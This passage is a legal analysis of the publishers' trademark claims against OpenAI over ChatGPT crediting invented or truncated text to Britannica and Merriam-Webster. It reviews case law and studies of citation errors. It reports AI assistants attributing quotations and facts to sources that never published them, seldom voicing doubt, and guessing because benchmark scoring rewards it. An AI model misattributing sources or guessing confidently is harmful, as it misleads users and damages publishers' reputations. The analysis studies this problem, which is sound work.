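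The lack of an example is a weakness, at least for now, because nobody can tell whether the answers came from the model's weights or from a web search, how prominently they named Britannica, or whether an ordinary question would produce them.

### What the publishers' examples show

In the examples that reporters described, the text was Britannica's or Merriam-Webster's. ChatGPT correctly credited Merriam-Webster with the definition of "plagiarize". Ticong does not mention any credit attached to the passages from "Education" and "Tourism". Those passages came from GPT-4, the only model named in the coverage, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT almost a year before the publishers sued.

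The answer about the Hamilton-Burr duel comes closest to a false credit. According to Angelo, ChatGPT added that Britannica had fact-checked the article. A reader could easily think this covered ChatGPT's answer, which no Britannica editor had seen. But Britannica prints a fact-checking credit on many of its online articles, so ChatGPT may only have repeated a true statement about the original. The publishers themselves say ChatGPT reproduced the quotes exactly, which makes it hard to argue that it credited Britannica with checking anything false.

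In their 2025 suit against Perplexity, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster allege that Perplexity "sometimes generates hallucinations in its outputs" and puts their names on them, but the paragraphs making that allegation also point to no example. The two examples they use for their trademark claim against Perplexity concern missing text. In one, a user told Perplexity to use only Britannica content and then asked for the exact passages from Britannica's article on druids. Perplexity returned genuine paragraphs but left others out. In the other, a user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics, and Perplexity condensed the much broader article "Physics". When the user asked for exact passages, Perplexity reproduced two sections and skipped the ones between them.

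The Perplexity complaint is more specific about how a credit looks on the screen. Perplexity places citations within its answers and a panel of sources at the top. The publishers object to its use of their names and logos, including Britannica's thistle. They also allege that citations discourage people from visiting the source, because a cited answer already looks reliable, and that hardly anyone reaches their websites through Perplexity's links. If ChatGPT's users behave the same way, few would discover a false credit by opening the page.

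Other plaintiffs have found examples of false attribution. In its 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, The New York Times said that one of OpenAI's GPT models was asked for an essay on newspaper reports linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The model gave the headline and date of a Times article that the newspaper had never published. The publishers could presumably find a similar example involving Britannica by asking ChatGPT enough questions, but OpenAI would then say that they had gone looking for it.

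### Where a wrong credit comes from

When ChatGPT answers from its weights, it has no record of which publisher each statement came from. It generates the credit token by token, like the rest of the answer, and "according to Britannica" is a likely way to introduce an encyclopaedic fact. The user sees Britannica's name, perhaps with an article title or web address that the model has also invented. *New sources of inaccuracy* treats hallucinations separately from misinformation that people spread because hallucinations involve no intent to deceive.

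Invented references were common in the models of 2023. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references. They could find no such work for 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's. Among GPT-4's references to real works, 24% contained substantial errors. These rates do not apply directly to attributions like "according to Britannica", because an academic reference has more parts to get wrong. But they show that GPT-4, the model behind some of the publishers' examples, could produce convincing references to works that did not exist.

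Web search removes much of this problem because the model can work from a retrieved page. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said in an interview quoted in the Perplexity complaint that answering only from retrieved pages can "reduce hallucinations a lot". But the model can still misread the page, for example by confusing two people or missing a qualification. It may also receive only an excerpt and fill in the rest from what it learned in training. The user then sees a real link to Britannica, possibly with the site's logo as a small icon, beside a statement that Britannica's article contradicts.

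The Times also gave an example of this. Bing Chat, a Microsoft product built on OpenAI's models, listed 15 heart-healthy foods as coming from a Times article, but 12 of them were not in it. This kind of error may be the most damaging for a reference publisher, because the real link makes the false statement more believable.

Mixing sources can also produce a false credit, even when every fact in the answer has a source. Suppose ChatGPT takes the date of the duel between Burr and Hamilton from Britannica and a theory about Burr's motives from a blog, then puts both in a paragraph that begins "According to Britannica". Even if the theory is true, the credit is false because Britannica didn't publish it. If a panel listed both websites, the user still couldn't tell that the theory came from the blog.

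Sometimes the only credit is a link at the end of a sentence, and the link may lead to a relevant Britannica article that does not contain the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four AI search products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, and found that about a quarter of the citations did not fully support the sentence they accompanied.

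A later test used medical questions, which are closer than news to what people look up in an encyclopaedia. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) used a language model to split answers into statements and compare each with its cited sources. Doctors checked a sample of the model's judgments. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support in the cited sources, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. An unsupported statement may still be true, but it is a problem for the cited publisher because readers will assume that the publisher said it.

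OpenAI can catch these errors more easily when ChatGPT has retrieved a page, because a second check can compare the answer with the page before the credit appears. Reed Smith's lawyers recommend roughly this. They also suggest suppressing or flagging a publisher's name unless a reliable link comes with it. For an answer generated from the model's weights, that would mean searching first or leaving out the name. A strict rule would also remove many correct credits, which publishers who complain that ChatGPT takes their readers would presumably not welcome.

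### How often AI tools name the wrong source

Most of the large tests of attribution concern news. *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, March 2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search tools. The researchers gave each tool an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

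The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles. It expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers and never declined to answer.

A licence did not guarantee a correct credit. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, had a deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten Chronicle excerpts. This supports Reed Smith's point that the trademark claim could matter even to a publisher that OpenAI pays.

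In the Tow Center test, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar started with genuine text and asked who had published it, whereas Britannica objects to receiving credit for text it did not publish. The two overlap when a tool names the wrong publisher, because that publisher then receives credit for someone else's article. But the test's 134 errors also include wrong dates, headlines and web addresses, so they do not show how often this happens. The test also differs from typical use, since few people paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from.

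In February 2025, the BBC published a test closer to Britannica's situation, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*. It asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. BBC journalists reviewed the answers and found that 19% of those citing BBC content introduced factual errors. They also found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

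That last figure is probably the best available comparison for the publishers' accusation. The BBC, like Britannica, promotes itself as accurate, and the test looked directly for words that the assistants had falsely attributed to it. A user who asks "What does Britannica say about the duel?" makes much the same request as the BBC's testers did.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31% they found serious sourcing problems, which include missing and misleading credits as well as false ones. The 31% figure overstates ChatGPT's rate because Gemini had serious sourcing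 problems in 72% of its answers, while ChatGPT and the other two assistants each had them in less than 25%.

None of these studies measured how often ChatGPT credits Britannica or Merriam-Webster with invented text. The rate could well be lower than for news, because articles about old events change little, many websites repeat the same facts, and a model is less likely to get a much-repeated fact wrong. Rare words and obscure biographies would be a harder test. OpenAI has also replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times since 2025, so the studies' percentages can't be taken as current rates.

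If their case resumes, the publishers may be able to measure directly how often ChatGPT credits them falsely. A search of ChatGPT conversations, like the one OpenAI's expert ran in the news cases, could find answers that name Britannica or Merriam-Webster. A random sample of those answers could then be compared with the publishers' text. The sampled conversations would also show how often users had asked for the publisher by name. Even a low rate might mean many false credits, given how many people use ChatGPT.

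### Why models guess

HackerNoon's *Because it cannot sue ChatGPT for mimicry* reproduces part of a brief from the New York Times case in which OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that models hallucinate because they are "not databases of information". According to Reed Smith, the publishers allege in paragraphs 107 and 112 of the Britannica complaint that OpenAI knows ChatGPT credits them falsely. The brief helps them show that OpenAI knew its models invent things, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew about false credits to Britannica in particular.

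Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) explain this more fully in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers. Part of the problem arises when a model first learns from text. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen such a fact only once has no good way to tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact wording of a particular Britannica entry may often be a fact of this kind.

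Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with only a 10% chance of being right still gains a tenth of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who choose models by their scores on such tests will tend to choose models that guess confidently.

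They propose telling the model how sure it must be and penalising wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure that a sentence comes from Britannica would lose 0.6 points on average by saying so, and should leave the name out.

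OpenAI's models had already begun to change in this direction. When OpenAI announced the paper in September 2025, it compared two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and gave no answer to 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no answer to 52%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 with web search was about 45% less likely than GPT-4o to make a factual error when answering typical ChatGPT questions.

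Those results suggest that wholly invented Britannica entries have become less common since GPT-4. They are weaker evidence about errors that occur after a search, because an answer can be factually correct and still credit the wrong publisher. As ChatGPT relies more on web pages and less on its weights, a false credit is more likely to come with a real link to Britannica.

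## False designation of origin: invented text credited to Britannica

Copyright is little use to Britannica when ChatGPT makes up the text, so the publishers rely instead on § 1125(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act. It applies to anyone who uses a name in commerce, in connection with goods or services, in a way likely to confuse people about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of those goods or services, or about a connection with another company. The publishers' argument needs four premises:

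1. Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster own valid trademarks.
2. OpenAI uses those marks in commerce, without permission, when ChatGPT credits invented text to them.
3. This use is likely to mislead an appreciable number of ordinary users about whether the text came from the publishers or had their approval.
4. It harms the publishers, or is likely to.

The publishers don't have to prove intent. OpenAI could be liable even though nobody there decided to put Britannica's name on a false statement.

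The complaint paragraphs that Reed Smith cites address some of the four premises. In paragraph 68 the publishers allege that their names appear on hallucinated text, which supports the second premise. In paragraph 111 they allege confusion, saying that users think the text is accurate because it is "sourced from, associated with, sponsored by, or approved by" the publishers. Paragraphs 107 and 112 concern what OpenAI knew. That knowledge doesn't establish any of the four premises, but it is relevant to the remedies and to OpenAI's good faith, which courts consider when they assess confusion.

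Paragraph 111 combines two mistakes. A user who reads an invented Britannica sentence may get the wrong date for the Hamilton-Burr duel, and may also wrongly think Britannica published that date. Only the second mistake is about source. If ChatGPT gave the wrong date without naming a source, the user would be just as misinformed about the duel, but Britannica would have no false designation claim. An invented quotation could violate the statute even if every fact in it were true.

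### The Cohere ruling

The publishers' best precedent is the trademark part of the decision in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. The law firm note *Cited And Indicted* (Thompson Coburn, 2025) suggests it may be the first decision to hold that misattributed hallucinations can create liability under the Lanham Act.

Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes and the Guardian, sued Cohere over Command, its family of language models. They alleged that when a user switched off Command's retrieval feature and asked for a particular article, Command often invented the entire text and presented it under the publisher's name. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims, but McMahon (2025) refused in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*.

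Cohere first argued that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, because its customers pay for access to the model rather than for a particular answer, and only the user who asked sees that answer. McMahon applied the Second Circuit's test of whether consumers saw the mark "in connection with a commercial transaction". The publishers alleged that Cohere's free online trial displayed their names to users and existed to win paying customers, and she found that sufficient. She also accepted that a false credit could divert traffic and subscriptions, since readers who trust an answer have less reason to visit the source. It did not matter that the publishers' own investigators had written the prompts.

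Cohere also argued that the publishers had not identified anyone who was actually confused. McMahon said they didn't need to at this stage, because the names in Command's answers were indistinguishable from the publishers' own. She also thought confusion was plausible because users could not readily tell that an article was invented. They might also assume that Cohere had a licence, since some publishers had announced licences with other AI companies.

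Cohere's last main argument was nominative fair use, the rule that lets people use a trademark to refer to its owner or the owner's goods. Cohere said it had named the publishers only to identify the article the user wanted, and that this was true even if the text was false. The publishers answered that by this logic anyone could put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel didn't make, and McMahon agreed with them.

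McMahon called herself "doubtful" that nominative fair use applied but expressly declined to decide. Cohere can raise it again once there is evidence. Thompson Coburn's note slightly overstates the ruling by reporting that she found the doctrine inapplicable, though a heading in her opinion does put it that way.

The ruling fits ChatGPT best when a user asks for Britannica's entry on a subject and ChatGPT invents one from its weights. It fits less well when ChatGPT names Britannica within its own answer, because Command allegedly presented the whole output as the publisher's article. A typical ChatGPT answer reports what Britannica supposedly says, as a journalist or student might.

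Two other differences favour Britannica. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, whose staff may check an answer before relying on it, while ChatGPT's users include schoolchildren. OpenAI has also licensed content from many publishers, so a user could reasonably assume that Britannica is one of them. But Stein does not have to follow McMahon's ruling.

The High Court in London went further in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), finding after a trial that early versions of an image generator had infringed Getty's trademarks by producing new pictures with versions of its watermarks on them. The judge stressed how limited the finding was, and English law differs from the Lanham Act. But putting Getty's watermark on an image it never owned is fairly similar to crediting Britannica with text it didn't write.

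### Valid marks and use in commerce

OpenAI is unlikely to dispute that the publishers' marks are valid. Britannica has published under its name since the eighteenth century. The one complication is "Webster's", which many American dictionaries have in their titles. In *Merriam-Webster v. Random House* (1994), the Second Circuit overturned a jury verdict for Merriam-Webster over Random House's *Webster's College Dictionary*. An answer that credits an invented definition to "Merriam-Webster" uses the company's mark, but an answer that credits it to "Webster's dictionary" may not.

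The second premise is more open to dispute. In a similar case brought by The New York Times and two of its subsidiaries, Perplexity has tried to limit the Cohere ruling. Its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) argues that the Cohere plaintiffs showed their names appearing in a free trial, a kind of advertising, whereas the Times has identified no advertisement for Perplexity that uses the Times's marks.

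That distinction seems weak. Perplexity and ChatGPT both have free versions and paid subscriptions. If a free trial counts as advertising because it exists to win subscribers, a free chatbot with a paid upgrade probably does too. The publishers could have more trouble with answers that only paying subscribers see, since those users have already bought the product, though they also decide each month whether to keep paying.

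OpenAI could argue more generally that it sells ChatGPT, whose answers sometimes mention Britannica, rather than answers under Britannica's name. But OpenAI does not seem to have made that argument against Ziff Davis, whose dilution claim also required use in commerce. On that claim, Stein addressed only arguments about whether the marks were famous. Given McMahon's ruling, Britannica would probably get past a motion to dismiss on this point.

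### What users would have to believe

Hardly anyone thinks that Britannica makes ChatGPT, so the publishers need users to hold some other false belief about source or approval. Users may think, for example, that Britannica wrote the words, checked ChatGPT's answer, or has a deal with OpenAI. The publishers appear to allege all three in some form. According to The Decoder, they say that ChatGPT gives the false impression that Britannica has endorsed its use.

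Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* reports that Perplexity answered the Times by arguing that merely citing a source does not suggest affiliation with it. This is a good answer to the theory about a deal, because readers see citations everywhere and do not normally take them as evidence of a business relationship. It is a much weaker answer when a user thinks Britannica wrote a sentence it did not write.

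Courts in New York usually judge whether confusion is likely with eight factors from *Polaroid v. Polarad Electronics* (1961). No single factor decides a case, and courts don't just count how many favour each side.

| *Polaroid* factor | A false credit to Britannica in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | Helps the publishers, since both names are old and well known |
| Similarity of the marks | Identical, but so is the name in any truthful reference to Britannica |
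| Proximity of the products | Close, since people use both to look up facts |
| Likelihood that the owner will enter the defendant's market | Helps the publishers, since Britannica already has a chatbot on its website |
| Actual confusion | Unknown; ChatGPT's records or a survey of users could provide evidence |
| Defendant's good faith | Disputed; the publishers allege that OpenAI knew about false credits, but a model's error is not a plan to exploit Britannica's name |
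| Quality of the defendant's product | Helps the publishers if the invented text is poor, because readers may blame Britannica for it |
| Sophistication of the buyers | Probably helps the publishers, since many people use ChatGPT casually and without paying |

The table overstates the publishers' case, although most of the factors seem to favour them. The Second Circuit designed the test for companies that sell their own products under similar names. It works less well when one company mentions another by name, because the marks will be identical even when the reference is accurate.

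McMahon's reasoning has the same problem. She said that courts need not apply the *Polaroid* factors when the two marks are identical. That makes sense for a counterfeit handbag, but a correct quotation from Britannica also uses an identical mark and confuses nobody. In a case like this, a finding of likely confusion has to rest mainly on the falsity of the credit.

The hardest question for Britannica is probably how its claim differs from a complaint about misquotation.

 

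OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT crediting invented text to Britannica is like a newspaper or an author misquoting a reference book. Newspapers and authors sell what they write, but a misquotation in a newspaper is not normally treated as trademark infringement, because readers understand that the newspaper is the source of the article and is reporting, accurately or not, what someone else said.

The publishers' best reply is that ChatGPT's invented text can substitute for the Britannica entry it misquotes. A user who asks ChatGPT what Britannica says about the duel wants that entry and gets an invented one instead, whereas a reader doesn't buy a newspaper to get Britannica's entry. On this view, the claim is stronger when the false text is longer and looks more like an entry, and weak when ChatGPT only writes "Britannica notes that" in passing.

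### When OpenAI may use Britannica's name

The leading Second Circuit case on nominative fair use is *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium v. Security University* (2016), usually called *ISC2*. The consortium certifies computer security specialists under the mark CISSP. Security University, which taught courses for the exam, advertised an instructor as a "Master CISSP". The instructor held the certification, but the consortium complained that "Master" suggested a higher level that didn't exist.

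The lower court had ruled for Security University. The Second Circuit sent the case back and told courts to consider three questions in addition to the *Polaroid* factors:

- Did the defendant need the mark to identify the product or service?
- Did it use only as much of the mark as it needed?
- Did it do anything to suggest sponsorship or endorsement, or otherwise misstate its relationship with the owner?

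The court also held that the three nominative fair use questions help a court decide whether a use is likely to confuse, and are not a separate defence that excuses a confusing use. That holding counts against Cohere's argument that naming a source is fair whether or not the credit is true.

An invented quotation does badly on the first question because there is no real Britannica text that ChatGPT needs the name to identify. It may pass the second because it uses only the plain word "Britannica". The publishers would concentrate on the third, arguing that a false credit misstates Britannica's connection with the answer.

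Judges in the Manhattan court have differed on when to decide nominative fair use. Perplexity cites decisions that considered it on a motion to dismiss, and one suggesting that the plaintiff must allege facts showing why the use was not fair. McMahon thought the question should wait for evidence. Britannica can reduce the risk of dismissal by pointing to specific answers in which the credit was false.

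### Passing off and *Dastar*

OpenAI might also rely on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), in which the Supreme Court limited the use of trademark law in disputes over authorship. Fox's copyright in a television series about the Second World War had expired. Dastar copied and edited the series, then sold it on video as its own work without crediting the original makers. Fox and others claimed that this was a false designation of origin.

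The Court ruled for Dastar. It held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods sold, not the author of the ideas or words in them. Dastar had made the videotapes, so it could truthfully name itself as their origin. A different rule would have let Fox use trademark law to control a work that was no longer under copyright.

Dastar had presented someone else's work as its own, which lawyers call reverse passing off. The publishers accuse OpenAI of ordinary passing off, which means presenting your own work as someone else's. McMahon relied on this difference when she rejected Cohere's *Dastar* argument. Britannica wants its name taken off text it didn't write, and is not trying to get credit for its own writing or extend an expired copyright.

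OpenAI could still argue that if "origin" means the producer of the goods and not the author of the words, a false statement about who wrote a paragraph might not concern origin. OpenAI produced the answer, and users know that. But the statute also covers confusion about sponsorship and approval, and *Dastar* did not remove those words.

The Second Circuit's decision in *King v. Innovation Books* (1992) supports the publishers. The makers of the film *The Lawnmower Man* had advertised it as "Stephen King's", although King's only involvement was having written a short story with that title. The court held that the credit was false and upheld an order against it. But it allowed the film-makers to say that the film was "based upon" King's story, because they had used a substantial part of it. The case predates *Dastar*, so OpenAI could question how much of it is still good law.

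Perplexity's lawyers also mention the First Amendment. Under *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the Second Circuit gives expressive works such as films more freedom to use names, unless the use explicitly misleads people about source. The Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), holding that it doesn't apply when a company uses a mark to identify the source of its own goods. OpenAI would presumably deny using Britannica's name that way. Even if a court agreed with OpenAI, an invented quotation credited to Britannica might well count as explicitly misleading.

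### Does a warning cure the confusion?

OpenAI warns users in a short notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. A similar warning helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in a Georgia state court. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money.

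The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. The journalist had received a message from ChatGPT that it could not open his link, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. He also had a copy of the real lawsuit and soon established that the accusation was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

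Walters's claim is only partly comparable to Britannica's. Walters had to show that a particular reader could reasonably have believed a false statement about him, and the only known reader didn't believe it. Britannica has to show that an appreciable number of users are likely to be mistaken about the source, and it doesn't have to prove fault.

The notice also warns users only that an answer may be inaccurate, not that Britannica may never have published the words in quotation marks. Some users will understand that ChatGPT can invent quotations, but others may think the quotation is the one part of the answer they don't need to check, because it seems to come from an encyclopaedia.

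Second Circuit law gives general warnings limited weight. In *Home Box Office v. Showtime* (1987), the court required a company relying on disclaimers to produce evidence that they would significantly reduce confusion. OpenAI could commission a survey to test whether its notice does this. It could also put a more specific warning next to the credit, along the lines Reed Smith's lawyers suggest, to distinguish an AI-written summary from one the publisher has approved.

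### Four possible answers

Suppose a user asks when the duel took place, and ChatGPT generates the answer, "According to Britannica, Burr shot Hamilton on July 11, 1804." If Britannica's article gives that date, the publishers have no false designation claim. The name is necessary to identify the source, ChatGPT uses nothing beyond the name, and the attribution is accurate. Britannica may lose a visit to its website, but that loss is not a trademark injury.

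The claim is much stronger if ChatGPT credits Britannica with a quotation about Burr's motives that Britannica never published. Readers take quotation marks to mean the publisher's exact words, so they would almost certainly be confused about who wrote them. The main doubt is whether a court would treat a single sentence as passing off or as an ordinary misquotation. If ChatGPT invented a full entry, the facts would be very close to those in the Cohere case.

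A wrong summary is harder to judge when it comes with a real link. Suppose ChatGPT links to Britannica's article on the duel but says that Hamilton shot Burr. The link correctly identifies a real page, which the user can open to find the mistake. Perplexity makes a similar argument about a false statement credited to The Athletic, the Times's sports publication, pointing out that the answer linked to the real article. A court could use *King* to distinguish between such cases. A summary that draws on Britannica's article but gets one detail wrong resembles the film that was based on King's story, while a summary that shares almost nothing with the linked article resembles the false "Stephen King's" credit. The wording would matter too, because "Britannica says that Hamilton shot Burr" is a false statement about Britannica, but a bare link at the end of a sentence may not be.

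In the last case, ChatGPT displays an accurate paragraph from another website beside Britannica's thistle logo. The published accounts of the OpenAI complaint don't describe an answer of this kind, but it is the closest of the four cases to traditional trademark infringement, since it puts Britannica's label on someone else's product. A logo is also harder to justify than a name, because the word "Britannica" would be enough to identify the source, and many people associate a logo with official approval. The conclusion might be different if the logo were a tiny icon in a list of several sources.

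### Harm from the credit itself

The publishers could claim harm to their reputation, because readers who discover that a "Merriam-Webster" definition is wrong may blame Merriam-Webster. They could also claim lost traffic, because readers who don't notice the error may see no reason to visit the dictionary's website.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), a false advertising case under the same subsection, the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that the misrepresentation injured its sales or commercial reputation. If the same approach applies here, the publishers can count only the visits they lose because of the false credit, not every visit they lose to ChatGPT. A user who gets a correct answer with no source named may also skip Britannica's website. The publishers may find it very hard to estimate how many visits they lost because of the false credit. Harm to reputation fits the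 claim better, although it is also difficult to measure.

### The claims against Perplexity

Several publishers have brought similar claims against Perplexity, but no ruling so far has tested them. Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, alleges that Perplexity invents text and attributes it to Dow Jones's publications, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case or move it to California, mainly arguing that the New York court lacked jurisdiction. The judge refused in August 2025 without having to consider whether a false credit violates the Lanham Act.

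The Times case is worth watching because Perplexity has attacked the trademark claims there directly, mainly for a lack of examples. It did not challenge the trademark claim in its motion against Britannica. The Times and its subsidiaries gave two examples of hallucinations. In one, Perplexity allegedly claimed that Wirecutter, the Times's product review site, had praised a product when it hadn't. The other was the false statement credited to The Athletic. Perplexity argues that the newspaper's own claim must fail because neither example involves the name "The New York Times". It also says that where the Times does show its name in Perplexity's answers, the newspaper is complaining about text that was copied accurately.

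OpenAI could make the same argument against Britannica, whose best-known examples are also accurate or nearly accurate copies. Perplexity's argument also implies that each publisher needs its own example, so an invented Britannica article would not support Merriam-Webster's claim. If the complaint lacks examples of invented text, the publishers could ask to add them when the stay ends.

The Times and the Chicago Tribune opposed Perplexity's motions in May. Law360's running list of coverage, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), showed no ruling as of June 2026. A decision by Judge Loretta Preska would not bind Stein, but it could show whether other judges in Manhattan accept McMahon's reasoning when it is applied to a chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources.

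The Dow Jones case may produce evidence from real users. In April 2026 the court ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs, rejecting its objection that this would be too burdensome (Moreno, 2026, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*). If the logs include the answers, Dow Jones could use them to measure how often ordinary users, and not only its own investigators, received invented text under its name.

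## Undisclosed omissions: genuine text shown as if complete

The publishers' false designation claim covers invented text and also undisclosed omissions, where an answer uses Britannica's words but leaves out or changes part of the article. According to Reed Smith's summary of paragraph 69, the publishers allege that such answers give users the false impression that the text is complete and accurate.

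Piracy Monitor combines the accusations about hallucinations and omissions into one quotation, which reads as if the hallucinations themselves left things out. *Copyright*, from the German news site heise online, quotes them as separate violations. The publishers also presented them separately in their suit against Perplexity.

An omission is harder to attack than invented text because the credit to Britannica is partly true. If ChatGPT drops a paragraph from a real Britannica article, Britannica wrote every word shown, but the user may still wrongly believe that the article is complete or that Britannica approved the shortened version.

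The published accounts of the complaint describe no answer of this kind from ChatGPT. The nearest examples, which are not especially strong, involve the articles on druids and physics in Encyclopædia Britannica and Merriam-Webster's *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). In both, the user asked for "the exact passages", which could mean accurate excerpts rather than the whole article. In the physics example, the user wanted to read about quantum physics, so many readers would think it sensible that Perplexity skipped the sections "Relativistic mechanics" and "Conservation laws and symmetry".

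No court has ruled on these examples, because Perplexity's motion to dismiss did not challenge the trademark claim. Bloomberg Law reported that Perplexity objected to "atypical usage", an objection that would apply equally to a request for exact passages.

### Monty Python's missing 24 minutes

The closest precedent is a lawsuit over the television comedy *Monty Python's Flying Circus*. In October 1975 the American network ABC broadcast three episodes as a 90-minute special. Its supplier, Time-Life Films, had cut 24 minutes to make room for advertisements and remove material that ABC considered offensive, including the words "hell" and "damn". The Monty Python group, which had earlier refused to let ABC show excerpts, sued when it learned that ABC planned a second special.

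The trial judge refused to stop the broadcast, but the Second Circuit barred ABC from showing the edited programmes again while the case continued. Judge Lumbard (1976), in *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc*, wrote that a description can be "technically true" and still violate the Lanham Act if it creates a false impression of a product's origin. ABC correctly named Monty Python as the writers and performers, but its cuts removed the climax of some sketches and essential parts of others, and viewers would blame Monty Python for the result. In one sketch, a father is dry at one moment and soaked the next because ABC left out his wife pouring a bucket of water over him.

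Britannica can make a similar argument. If ChatGPT removes the sentence that makes an article accurate, readers may think that Britannica's editors were careless.

The court in *Gilliam*, however, was deciding only whether the group would probably win. It found that ABC had probably infringed copyright, relying especially on the size of the cuts, about 27% of the programmes, and on a contract that restricted editing. Britannica has no comparable agreement with OpenAI about how ChatGPT may edit its articles. Lumbard also rejected the group's argument that any editing would infringe, since even a licensee with no express right to edit has a little latitude, so leaving one paragraph out of a long article might not infringe.

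The judges also disagreed about whether a notice would solve the problem. Judge Murray Gurfein, who agreed with the result, thought that the credit was correct "so far as it goes" and that the Lanham Act doesn't protect artistic integrity. He thought ABC would comply with the Act if it told viewers that Monty Python hadn't approved the editing. The majority doubted that a few words could undo the impression left by a broadcast, because viewers had no complete version to compare it with and anyone who tuned in late would miss a notice at the beginning.

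Gurfein's solution seems better suited to ChatGPT than to television. Television viewers who tune in late can miss a notice, but OpenAI can put one right beside the shortened text, with a link that lets users compare it to the full version.

### Face powder and spark plugs

Older cases concern companies that altered genuine products and resold them under the maker's name. In *Prestonettes v. Coty* (1924), Prestonettes bought Coty's loose face powder, mixed it with a binder and sold it as pressed compacts. It also rebottled Coty's perfume. Coty wanted to stop Prestonettes from using the Coty name without permission. The Supreme Court let Prestonettes name Coty on the compacts if the label said that the companies were unconnected and that Prestonettes had made the compact from Coty's powder. Prestonettes also had to print Coty's name in the same lettering as the rest of the statement.

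The Court took a similar approach in *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947). Sanders repaired used Champion spark plugs and sold them with Champion's name still on them. The Court let him continue if he clearly stamped "Repaired" or "Used" on each plug. It added that some repairs might be so extensive that the original name would be wrong even with such a label.

These cases explain why the publishers emphasise that the omissions are undisclosed. If the same reasoning applies to text, OpenAI may attribute a shortened article to Britannica as long as it discloses the cuts. But an alteration could be so drastic that no label would justify the attribution, for example if ChatGPT removed the half of an article that contradicted the other half.

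Later Second Circuit decisions support both sides. In *Original Appalachian Artworks v. Granada Electronics* (1987), the court stopped an importer from selling genuine Cabbage Patch dolls made for the Spanish market, which came with adoption papers in Spanish and without access to the usual adoption service for American buyers. That helps Britannica, because the dolls themselves were authentic and the problem was what came with them. But in *Hamilton International v. Vortic* (2021), the court ruled for a company that turned antique Hamilton pocket watches into wristwatches. It treated full disclosure as one factor in whether buyers were likely to be confused, and the trademark owner still had to prove confusion. OpenAI would therefore not be liable merely for failing to mention a cut.

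The comparison with goods is also imperfect. Coty made the powder and Champion made the spark plugs, but Britannica supplied only the words, and OpenAI's computers produce the copy that a ChatGPT user sees.

### *Gilliam* after *Dastar*

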